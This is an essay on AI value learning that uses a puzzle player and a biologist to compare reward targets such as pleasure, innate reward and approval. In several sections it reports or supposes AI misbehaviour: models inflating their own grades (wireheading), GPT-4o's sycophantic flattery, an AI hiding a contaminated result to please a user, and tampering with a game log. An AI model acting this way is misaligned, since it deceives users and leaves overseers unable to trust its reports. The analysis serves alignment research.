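In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the AI should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

Their mathematical model has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where it gets no reward and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. When it gets out, it reaches an *instrumental goal*, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward, M, and then leads back to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal for ever, for an average reward of −1 per step.

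Suppose a player wants pleasure. The common state is looking for a new idea, the instrumental goal is the frustrating struggle to make the idea work, and the terminal goal is the joy when the last piece fits. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, going round gives her an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the AI mistakenly gives the struggle a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the joy. It then calculates that going round earns about 1.03 per step and staying with the struggle earns 5 per step. It will therefore try to keep her struggling, which is the worst thing it could do for her.

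In the general result, the AI's reward function is a mixture,

(1 − β) × *r* + β × *V*,

where *r* is the person's true reward for being in a state and *V* measures how much reward she can expect from that state onwards. The number β says how far the AI confuses the two. However small β is, as long as it isn't zero, an AI that maximises this mixture will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

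An AI can easily learn this confusion from people's choices. In one common method, people see two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the AI is trained on the assumption that they consider only the rewards within the clips. But a person may prefer a clip because of what she expects to happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way, an AI given unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting point will learn to rank states entirely by their prospects, provided that the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, it learns some combination of rewards and prospects.

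Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect such failures when very rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. But they have proved the result only for their three-state model, and they think their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

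Puzzles do seem to meet both conditions. The player can solve a level for the first time only once, but she can be close to solving it all evening. If she wants pleasure and the AI assumes she values the game for its own sake, it may keep her playing long after she has stopped enjoying herself. It might even choose levels that she never finishes, because finishing one ends the session. Similarly, an AI that valued promising results for their own sake might keep supplying them to the biologist and never let him reach the answer.

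The AI could also make the reverse mistake. Suppose the player values playing itself, and her enjoyment matters mainly because it keeps her at the game. After many ordinary evenings, the AI might give enjoyment a reward of its own and then discover that a pill produces it more easily than good puzzles do. This fits the three-state model less well, because pleasure from a pill wouldn't lead to any playing, so little of value would follow it. The AI would be wrongly extending a pattern from ordinary evenings to the pill. But the outcome would be much the same, because the player would get a lot of enjoyment without the playing she wanted.

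Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to avoid confusing rewards with prospects. Their AI estimates both the person's reward function and her expectations, which may be false, about what will follow each clip. They prove that it can recover her true preferences if some reward function represents them and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following from it.

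The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the other side. The AI recovered the same goal from both people's choices, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips for reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the person's expectations about the future then cancelled out.

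An AI could use the same idea with the player by asking her to compare an evening of play with an evening on the pill, where both leave her equally rested and with the same levels finished. If she still preferred to play, it couldn't be for the sake of what came afterwards. But she might be wrong about how the pill would feel *during* the evening, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies, because the method assumes a particular rule for how people choose, which the simulated people followed but real people may not.

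### Asking her, and letting her try

The AI could also use other kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, as long as each rules out something the other doesn't. Most of the sources they examine leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment, so adding more of them from that environment won't help much.

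The simplest addition is to ask the player for her reasons. If she says, "I'd still want to solve it myself if the pill felt better," she addresses the point her refusal left open. But people's reports about their values are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change them. In another study, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one answer. The AI could ask about several specific cases, in different orders, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

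A model of a player's preferences would also have to include how her words relate to her values, because talking is a kind of behaviour too. She may say she plays for fun without ever having considered whether she means the feeling or the playing.

The AI might learn more from her reactions to being deceived. Suppose she learns that a fault in the game has been marking levels as solved when they weren't. A player who wanted only pleasure might wish nobody had told her, whatever she thought about pills. One who wanted to solve the levels would probably be glad to know, and might go back and finish them. Her reaction could separate the two hypotheses that tied in the table, without the AI having to offer her a pill.

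But the pleasure-seeker might also go back, if knowing that her progress is false stops her from enjoying it. An angry player may object to being misled about anything, so her anger doesn't show what she wants from puzzles. The AI couldn't arrange such a test without deceiving her, so it would have to wait for accidents or ask her about imaginary ones.

Finally, the AI could make sure her choice is informed. Suppose she agrees to try the pill for one evening and finds that it does give 10 units of pleasure. The next day the AI offers it again. She should now refuse with probability 0.119 if she first refused only because she expected 5 units, but still with probability 0.953 if she values playing. A second refusal would raise the probability of the activity view from 47% to about 88%, and leave a probability of about 11% that she seeks pleasure and had misjudged the pill.

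This calculation assumes that trying the pill changes only her beliefs. It might also change what she wants, or make her crave the pill without enjoying it much, as some drugs do. If she accepted it the second time, the AI couldn't be sure whether she had discovered what she wanted all along. If she values playing, she may see no reason to try the pill. The AI could instead give her reports from people who have taken it. These wouldn't alter her brain in the same way, but she might not believe them.

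## Training an AI to maximise pleasure, approval or human reward

If an AI can't work out from the player's choices what she values, its designers might give it a target that is easier to measure. They could train it to make her feel good, to supply what human brains treat as rewarding from birth, or to win her approval. All three targets depend on what goes on inside her head, so an AI might do well on any of them without her solving a puzzle.

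### Felt pleasure

An AI can't observe pleasure directly, so it would need a stand-in, such as a brain scan, the player's facial expression or a mood slider like the one in *PowerWash Simulator*. A weak system given the slider would probably suggest games that had cheered the player up before. A stronger one might find ways to raise her rating without improving her mood. It could ask how she feels only in the minute after she solves a level, or tell her that other players rate their evenings much higher.

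*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) shows how readily a model can learn to raise its reward without doing better work. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, a model's reward was the grade it gave its own answers. On the summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the outside measure was the reward, so the model wrote worse summaries when it graded itself. The other model still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

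Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best strategy for a system maximising reward if tampering is always available and always earns the maximum reward, while honest work always earns less. If honest work earns at most 0.8 a round and tampering earns 1, the system loses at least 0.2 in reward each round it works honestly, however far ahead it plans.

These were small models, and they could just write down a high grade. An AI would have to influence the player to get a higher reading from her, which is harder. But grades rose furthest above quality on the summaries, where it is least clear what a good answer is, and a reading of a person's mood can't be checked against a correct answer either.

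A perfect measure of pleasure would stop the AI from faking the reading, but the AI could still deceive the biologist. The easiest way to delight him may be to tell him that his experiment has worked. If the AI noticed that a contaminated reagent had produced the result, it would have a reason to keep quiet, and later to hide the evidence. That would be bad for him if he wants to know what the protein does.

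### Feelings as evidence of values

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also starts from feelings, but he wants an AI to learn from them rather than maximise pleasant ones. He thinks choices alone are a poor guide to what people value. In the "Less Is More" test, children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An AI that looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

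His alternative relies on *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with an experience or a thought. He suggests that the brain forms concepts by grouping together situations that have led to reward, and that these concepts carry affect of their own. He defines human values as such concepts. He finds some support in a program that learned to play *Space Invaders*, whose internal representation placed equally promising game positions close together even when they looked different.

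An AI built on this idea would first find out what a person finds rewarding. It would then map her concepts, record how good or bad each one feels to her, and use the map to rank outcomes. If the player likes the thought of working out a puzzle but is repelled by the thought of the pill, Sotala's AI would conclude that she values working things out, and would help her do that. An AI that maximised pleasure would give her the pill if it felt better than the game.

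The map can also include values that outlast the rewards that produced them. Suppose praise first drew the biologist to proteins. His interest counts as a value in its own right if he still cares about them now that the praise has stopped, but it was instrumental if it would have faded with the praise.

Knowing the reasons behind a preference also helps when technology changes the options. Sotala gives the example of American landowners, who traditionally controlled everything above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Owners probably lost little they cared about, but nobody could have known this just from knowing that they wanted to own everything up to the sky. An AI that knew only the player's choices would have the same difficulty judging the pill.

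The proposal has trouble telling which bad feelings reflect a value. If the player recoils from the pill only because she is squeamish about drugs, the map will look much the same as if she cared about real puzzles. It may also undervalue things that people pursue without pleasure. Sotala prioritises liking over wanting, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it would discount the wishes of a biologist who has worked on a protein for ten years without pleasure because he wants to understand it.

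Pleasure could also return as the target in unfamiliar cases. When the AI is unsure about a scenario, Sotala suggests that it estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how much she would come to value it. A year on the pill might score very well on this test. The AI would also have to judge its own actions by her present values, and it couldn't rewrite her brain if those values opposed it. This should protect a player who hates the idea of the pill, but it may not protect her from slower changes, because Sotala would let an AI nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy if their existing values permit it. A player who doesn't mind a few recommendations might find a year later that she only likes easy puzzles.

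### The reward function people are born with

An AI could instead aim at the things people are born disposed to treat as rewards. Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly on this target would be good for the person living it. He compares such a life with the goods in *objective list theories*, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists he uses include pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, and *perfectionist* goods such as knowledge, achievement and excellence in play or work.

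A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little injury or illness. It would also include good relationships, if people need real friends and family to get much social reward. Butlin thinks the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing from such a life. But psychologists have argued that people are motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals for their own sake, and some theories count progress in learning as a reward. If these claims are right, a high-reward life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Other innate rewards might add achievement and excellence.

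A simulation by Singh and colleagues, which Sotala describes, suggests why evolution might have produced such rewards. The simulated creatures could not increase their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded simple skills in that half, because the creatures needed those skills for more complicated tasks later. This gave them a head start over creatures that had to learn everything as adults.

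An AI that maximised innate reward might treat the player and the biologist fairly well. It would give the player puzzles just hard enough to keep her improving, and it would help the biologist understand his data. But it would keep her on puzzles, or him on that protein, only as long as that produced the most reward. If she stopped improving, it might move her on to the violin, however much she loved the game.

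Butlin gives three reasons for doubt. One is that people's brains produce their own reward signals, which is also the source of Juechems and Summerfield's reward paradox. Butlin cites the computer scientist Andrew Barto, who compares the part of us that learns to a little person inside the mind, for whom the rest of the brain is part of the environment. If so, stimulating the brain could produce a high-reward life without friends or learning.

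Another doubt is whether pleasure is the same thing as reward. If it is, any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one in an experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, because the machine could produce the signal without the reward, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. It also doesn't follow if pleasure is one of several kinds of reward, since the machine might not provide the others.

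Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Researchers widely accept that the brain uses several systems to learn what things are worth, and these systems might not share a reward function. If the player has two learning systems that disagree, the AI has to weigh them, and neither system determines what the weights should be. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong model of how people value things, in which case they may have no reward function at all.

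The optimistic case also depends on the condition that social reward requires real friends. If a chatbot that seems to care about the player triggers the same reward, an AI trained to maximise it has no incentive to introduce her to real people. Learning doesn't have to be about anything real to be rewarding either, as the biologist's simulated chemistry showed.

### Approval

Companies already train chatbots partly on approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

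During this stage of training, a model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored highly. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since the company thought that changes to the model's memory of past conversations, among other things, might also have contributed.

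OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to shape the update, so it was a poor way to find the update's flaws.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic system may exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, because thumbs-down ratings catch mistakes that annoy people but miss flattery that they enjoy.

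Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever led to it. Here, that could have been just a habit of agreeing, so the model need not have wanted approval.

Suppose the biologist shows such a model his fourth run and asks whether it looks convincing. If the answer is yes, he presses thumbs-up. If the answer is to test the reagent first, he may press thumbs-down that evening and be grateful two years later. Similarly, the player might welcome a hint when she is most frustrated, then wish she had solved the level herself.

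Approval has one advantage over pleasure as a target, because people can disapprove of a pleasant offer. If the AI asks the player before giving her the pill, she can say no, but once she has taken it she may well be delighted. An AI that counted only ratings given afterwards would therefore have a reason not to ask first.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help the biologist if he eventually discovered the contamination, but if nobody ever did, he might be satisfied for the rest of his life. Whether that is good for him depends on whether well-being is more than satisfaction, and collecting ratings for longer won't answer that question.

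In its later account, OpenAI partly separates users' satisfaction from their welfare. It wrote about people's *welfare* and undertook to block a release if its testers had serious concerns, even when the figures from users looked good. This treats a user's satisfaction as evidence about whether a model is good for them, which other evidence can outweigh.

### Mixing pleasure with preferences

Since each of these targets leaves something out, a designer might combine two. Armstrong (2019), in *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, imagines an AI that maximises

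*U*(*q*) = *q* × *U*ₚ + (1 − *q*) × *U*ₕ,

where *U*ₚ somehow expresses a person's preferences, *U*ₕ expresses their pleasure, and *q* is the weight on preferences. He takes for granted that a utility function can express someone's preferences, an assumption that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges.

Armstrong thinks that any *q* between 5% and 95% would give an acceptable future. At 5%, people would generally be happy, and the AI would follow their preferences as long as this didn't make them unhappy. At 95%, it would carry out any preference that didn't cause huge misery. These futures could be very different, but he thinks few people would risk the survival of the universe to move *q* within this range. He expects trouble outside this range. At 0%, people would be happy but would no longer matter as agents, because the AI would ignore what they want. At 100%, they might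 get everything they prefer and be miserable.

The player's case makes the middle range look less safe. Suppose she prefers real play to anything else, and direct brain stimulation again feels ten times as good as her game. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, the game scores 1 for preference and 0.1 for pleasure, and stimulation scores 0 and 1. The AI then chooses stimulation whenever *q* is below about 47%, which covers nearly half of the range that should be safe. At 5%, for example, stimulation scores 0.95 and the game 0.145.

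Armstrong partly answers this by pointing out that the conflict disappears if a happy pill leaves people free to follow their preferences. If the AI could stimulate the player's brain while she really played, that would score 1 on both counts, and the AI would favour it for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Even a small weight on preferences is then enough, and it is too small only when she has to choose between the stimulation and the game.

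The researcher Wei Dai made a more general objection in the comments. He asked why, if a *q* close to 0 is a disaster, 5% isn't close enough. If lowering *q* from 100% to 5% halves *U*ₚ, and *U*ₚ turns out to be the correct utility function, the loss in expected utility is as bad as a 50% risk of an existential catastrophe that destroys everything of value. Armstrong replied that no value of *q* is the true one, because human preferences are partly undefined and people care about both things. But he agreed that his argument was too vague. He thinks the important thing is to give every preference some real influence, and that a "smooth minimum" of the two utilities might do this better than a weighted sum.

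Scoring an evening by whichever utility is lower gives a different result from a weighted sum. Under this minimum, an evening of the game scores 0.1 and an evening of stimulation scores 0. If the AI can divide the evening between them, a weighted sum gives all of it to one or the other, except at the exact weights where the two tie. The minimum gives about 53% of the evening to the player's game and the rest to stimulation. She might think half the evening was wasted, but she would still get to play.

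### What is a unit of pleasure worth?

Another commenter, John Wentworth, objected that the scale of *U*ₕ is arbitrary. If we double all its values, it represents a person's happiness just as well but has twice the influence on the sum. A weight of 5% therefore has no definite meaning unless we also specify the units.

The same problem arises when the AI is unsure which single view is true. In the earlier pill example, the pill gave 10 units of pleasure and the game gave 8. On the activity view, actually playing the game was worth 3 and everything else was worth 0. The table shows how much the player loses if the AI gives her the wrong option.

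| The AI gives her | Loss if the pleasure view is true | Loss if the activity view is true |
|---|---|---|
| The game | 2 | 0 |
| The pill | 0 | 3 |

If the AI's credence in the pleasure view is *p*, the expected loss is 2*p* from giving her the game and 3(1 − *p*) from giving her the pill. The game is the better choice when *p* is below 0.6. But if we double the unit of the activity view, so that really playing is worth 6, that threshold rises to 0.75.

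The choice of unit can matter as much as the evidence. Before the player refused the pill, the AI considered three hypotheses equally likely, and two of them were versions of the pleasure view, so *p* was about 0.67. One refusal lowered it to about 0.53. If the pill gives 10 units, that refusal changes the AI's decision from the pill to the game. With the doubled unit, the AI would have chosen the game even before the refusal.

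Her ordinary choices alone do not determine the unit of utility. She picks the game over television on about 95% of evenings. If a unit of utility affects her choices equally on both views, a value of 3 fits this rate, whereas a value of 6 predicts 99.8%. But if a unit of activity value affects her choices only half as much as a unit of pleasure, a value of 6 fits just as well.

Armstrong suggested that people could rank how intense their preferences are against how intense their enjoyments are. He thinks the method doesn't have to be very good as long as it avoids crazy results. Another option is *max-min normalisation*, which gives the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1 on each scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five such methods and finds that only max-min normalisation satisfies all four conditions it considers. With this normalisation, the threshold is about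 0.71 if television, the game and the pill are the only options.

However, the answer depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people can suffer far more than they can enjoy themselves. Suppose we add torture to the list, at −990 units of pleasure. The pleasure scale now covers 1,000 units, so the difference between the game and the pill shrinks to 0.002, and the threshold rises to 0.998. The AI would give the player her game unless it were almost certain of the pleasure view, even though she was never at risk of torture. The commenter expected a mixture scaled like this to leave people mildly unhappy all the time, because small gains in pleasure would hardly count.

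### The hedonist's case

A hedonist can reply that several of these failures come from measuring pleasure badly. An AI that manipulates a mood slider, or stimulates a part of the brain that produces craving rather than pleasure, isn't maximising pleasure. Better ways of measuring pleasure would help in both cases.

The hedonist can add that pleasure counts as good in every major theory of a good life. Butlin's list of objective goods includes it. Desire theories count it for anyone who wants it, which is nearly everyone, and hedonists think only pleasure is good in itself. Knowledge and achievement aren't as widely accepted across these theories. So an AI that doesn't know which theory is true would do some good according to all of them by making people happier.

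Ignoring pleasure could also go very badly. Armstrong's example is some forms of depression, in which a person is miserable but unwilling to change. An AI that did whatever people chose would leave that person miserable. One commenter asked in what sense preferences are really his own if satisfying them would be a disaster. Armstrong replied that he meant preferences in a naive sense, where anything a person chooses or agrees to is fine.

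Another commenter saw no need for a separate pleasure term, since people's preferences already include a preference for pleasure. That would be right if the AI knew those preferences perfectly. An AI that infers preferences from choices may miss how much a depressed person would like to feel better, and giving pleasure some direct weight would protect that person from the mistake.

This is a good argument for including pleasure in the target, but not for leaving everything else out. On an objective list theory, a life of constant stimulation has plenty of one good, pleasure, but lacks friendship, knowledge and achievement. The argument is also much stronger for relieving misery than for increasing pleasure without limit. If the biologist were depressed, an AI could help him get treatment without interfering with his research. It would have a reason to take him away from the laboratory only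 if it were trying to make him feel as good as possible.

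## Building the real activity into a learned utility function

Suppose an AI has somehow learned that the player wants to solve her puzzles herself. It still needs a utility function that expresses this. The most obvious one fails because it assigns 1 to a solved level and 0 to an unsolved one, regardless of who solves it. If she has an even chance of solving tonight's level, letting her try has an expected utility of 0.5. The AI could solve the level in a second, for a utility of 1, so it solves the level instead of letting her try.

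This function scores only how the evening ends. Like Armstrong's dinner guest, the player needs a function that ranks whole evenings. It has to score a *history*, which is everything that happens from start to finish, including who makes each move and what they know at the time. The table compares the two kinds of function, using invented numbers.

| What happens | Utility of the end state | Utility of the whole history |
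|---|---|---|
| She works out the moves and solves the level | 1 | 1 |
| She works at it all evening and doesn't solve it | 0 | 0.6 |
| The AI solves it while she is asleep | 1 | 0 |
| She copies the solution from a website | 1 | 0 |
| The AI secretly makes the level easier, and she solves it | 1 | 0.3 |

If the AI scores whole histories, leaving her alone is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is more than it can get by interfering. The value in the last row depends on what she knows. If she had chosen an easier setting herself, the same moves might be worth nearly 1, but here she believes she has solved a harder level than she did.

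### Rewards with a memory

Many AI systems don't score whole histories. They learn a reward for each moment and add the rewards up, so that

*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action someone takes in state *s*ₜ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this works only if each state already contains everything relevant about the past. Otherwise the sum can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, or to have a life that makes sense as a story.

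Suppose that solving a level of the puzzle is worth 1 to the player if she hasn't read the solution and 0 if she has. Reading the solution to a level she never plays is worth 0. If the state is only the position of the crates, the reward for the winning push can't depend on what she has read. It has to be 1 to be correct when she hasn't read the solution. To bring the total down to 0 when she has, the AI would have to assign a reward of −1 to reading it. But then reading the solution to a level she never plays would also be worth −1 instead of 0.

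The remedy is to record in the state whether she has read the solution. The winning push can then earn 1 if she hasn't and 0 if she has. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under four assumptions about what the hypothesis means, rewards of this kind can express a person's goals if and only if the person's preferences satisfy five axioms.

Adding facts to the state creates a new risk, because an AI might tamper with the record of those facts. If the state contains a line in the game's log that reads "solved by the player", the AI can solve the level and write the line itself. The utility function has to refer to what the player did rather than to the log, which is only evidence of it.

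Scoring whole histories also makes a person's values harder to learn, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation, that she values doing exactly what she does, becomes even harder to rule out. In an example from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or may value only that exact sequence of purchases. A function over histories may also take too long to compute or maximise.

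A compromise is to allow only histories that a short rule can describe. *Reward machines* do this by giving the reward function a small memory, and *temporal logics* by using formal statements about the order of events. "She solves the level without having read the solution" is a rule of this kind. An AI has a reasonable chance of learning it from her behaviour if the AI can tell when the rule applies.

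### A real opponent and a true theory

That proviso is hard to meet because the game records where the crates go, but not whether the player worked out the moves or remembered them from a video. The AI has to infer this, so it is a *latent variable*, a quantity in someone's model of the world that they never observe directly. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of the things people value are latent variables too. We care about trees, cars and other people, and we infer them from the light and sound that reach us.

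Wentworth imagines a person as an ideal decision-maker. This person's model of the world contains many variables, *X*, and she takes the action that maximizes the expected value of her utility function, *u*(*X*). Most of the variables are latent, and she cares about their true values, not her estimates. For example, she may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if she never finds out. She can even care about people she will never meet or think about, because to choose well she only has to compare the parts of the world that her actions affect. Her choices therefore can't show how much she values those people's happiness, even if she never makes a mistake.

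A player who wants to beat a real person at online chess has a value of this kind. Suppose a game against a person is worth 1 to her and a game against a program is worth 0. Strangers online don't say much, so she is only 90% sure that a real one is a person. The AI could instead give her a program that makes jokes and complains about its internet connection, which she would be 99% sure was a person. An AI that maximises her *estimate* of the game's value would choose the program, at 0.99, over the stranger, at 0.9, even though the game against the program is actually worth 0 to her.

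This could happen even if the AI knew that she wants a human opponent. Abram Demski, whose writing gave the pointers problem its name, warns that an AI which tries to influence a hidden variable it doesn't share may end up trying to convince people that all is well. He suggests that the AI instead use estimates that the person herself would consider more accurate than her own. A patient may trust a good psychiatrist more than himself to judge how depressed he is. Similarly, the player could let the AI judge who is human, as long as she has good reason to think it is trying to get the answer right.

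Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. In one, a genocide is going on in a country that the news hardly covers. She doesn't notice it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When she does see a mass grave, she ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. Similarly, if an AI showed the biologist scenes from two careers, he might prefer the one with the prize because the pictures didn't show the contaminated reagent.

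The AI could ask people to rank its *actions* instead, which removes the incentive to choose flattering pictures. But then people have to predict what those actions will do, and often they can't. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker judging a proposal for genetic engineering.

### When the AI has no matching variable

So far the AI has had its own concept of a real opponent, but it may lack one. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants more than the belief that the ghosts are happy. But if there are no ghosts, the AI can't make them happy, and it isn't clear what satisfying the wish would mean.

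Ordinary cases can go wrong in a milder way. The chess player divides her opponents into people and programs. A more knowledgeable AI may find that many of the people let a program choose some of their moves. Its model might record what share of the moves in each game came from a person and what share from a program, with no sharp line between real and fake opponents. The biologist wants to know what his protein does, but it may do different jobs in different tissues, so his question may have no single answer.

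Wentworth thinks this leaves the AI with two bad options. It can adopt the biologist's model and predict experiments badly, or keep its own model, which may not contain what the biologist wanted to know. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

He thinks the problem may be solvable in some cases. The concept of a tree describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and we can learn something about other trees by studying one. Even an AI with a very different model would probably notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction. "Worked it out herself" may be a similar pattern. A player who worked out one level can usually solve a similar one the next day, but a player who copied the moves often can't.

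*Which values are stable under ontology* takes the more optimistic view that real values survive any such change of model. When people learned that they consist of atoms and not immortal souls, they redescribed what they valued but didn't stop valuing each other. This is a good reason not to expect values to collapse whenever someone learns more science. But an AI would need to know *how* a particular person would redescribe her values. One chess player might decide that an opponent who took advice from a program on three moves still counts as real, while another might feel cheated.

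### Rewards that no one perceives

An AI that cares about a hidden fact also has to find out how well it is doing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees its reward at every step. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies learners that don't see the reward but can estimate it with an experiment, which may take substantial resources.

In one of her examples, an agent that wants paperclips faces a closed box containing scrap metal and mechanical arms. It can move the arms with levers on the outside, but it can see inside only by opening a shutter, which makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made. The agent can learn which levers work by looking now and then, but after that it has to keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see.

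An AI that aims for the player to be absorbed in her puzzle has much the same difficulty, because asking her whether she is absorbed interrupts her. An AI rewarded only for her answers would keep asking, but this one should ask occasionally, learn which puzzles suit her, and otherwise leave her alone.

Kosoy shows that some hidden rewards are impossible to learn about. Suppose one hypothesis says that action A earns the reward, another says that action B does, and every observation is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Experience can't help the agent choose between them. She therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe if it followed each possible course of action from there. If no experiment could distinguish two states, they count as the same state and get the same reward. She also requires the reward of a mixture to be the average of its parts, weighted by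 their probabilities, so a situation that has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0 is worth 0.3. With one further technical condition, for every such reward function there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward.

Nozick's machine seems to break this rule. If a woman inside could never discover that she is in a tank, none of her experiments could distinguish the tank from real life, so the two would have to get the same reward. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past observations as well as its present state. The woman saw the machine before she got into it, so such a reward could be lower in the tank. But Kosoy warns that an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again, and Nozick's machine makes its users forget. An AI outside the tank can still see her floating in it, so it can act on her wish for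 a real life even when she can no longer check whether it has.

### Reward as evidence about values

Kosoy's agent knows what it wants but has to find out whether it has got it. People are often unsure of both. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that the brain learns about its own values roughly as it learns about anything else, using reward signals as evidence. When the biologist enjoys his first week in a laboratory, his enjoyment is evidence about what he values, but it isn't the thing he values.

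Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a computer-generated object on a television screen. The object exists only in the pictures, but a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The object is worth believing in because it makes the pictures much easier to predict. Values are real in the same sense if a consistent set of them makes a person's reward signals easier to predict. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim. If someone's reward signals followed no such pattern, her beliefs about her values would not refer to anything.

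The comparison lets them separate a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If the viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only her beliefs have changed, but if the pictures show one object before and a different one afterwards, the object has changed. They count the effects of ageing and having children as changes in values. Someone who thought she wanted power, but finds that she has always been too squeamish to step on other people for it, has learned about values she already had.

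If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, the viewer will suspect a fault in the television. Wentworth and Lorell think people should treat a drug rush similarly, as a fault in the signal rather than evidence of what is valuable. This would explain why someone can believe that Stock's pill would feel wonderful and still not want it.

### A hidden parameter

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) develops the idea more formally. He observes that we expect reward to be both simple enough to teach a brain and what the brain is ultimately trying to get. The theory that reward consists of innate signals fits the first expectation, and the theory that it consists of reaching acquired goals fits the second. He proposes that the signals teach, while the mind tries to get a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*.

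Perception works in a similar way. Light from a tree stimulates the retina, and the brain uses the signal to judge how far away the tree is. The signal is only evidence of the distance, and an optical illusion can make it misleading.

In the formal version, a parameter θ determines the basic value of each event, written *u*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the old state, *a* the action and *s*′ the new state. The agent doesn't know the true θ. After each event it receives an observation, *o*, which may be a reward signal, and it knows how likely each observation would be under each θ. It then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

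new belief in θ ∝ P(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, θ) × old belief in θ.

The agent chooses actions by their expected basic value, averaged over everything θ might be. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same.

The pleasure view and the activity view can then serve as two hypotheses about the player's θ. Suppose she gives each a probability of 50%, takes a pill for one evening and gets a very strong reward signal. If she assumes that her signals always reflect basic value, she might think such a signal has a probability of 0.9 on the pleasure view and 0.1 on the activity view. Her belief in the pleasure view should then rise to 90%. But if she knows that the pill sets off the signal whatever θ is, the signal has the same probability on both views, say 0.99, so it isn't evidence for either and her belief should stay at 50%.

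This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead. Producing the signal directly doesn't change θ or create any basic value. The agent would only be giving itself misleading evidence about its target. De Font-Reaulx notes that people treat compulsive phone scrolling as a disorder, and that they can resist it when they think about it.

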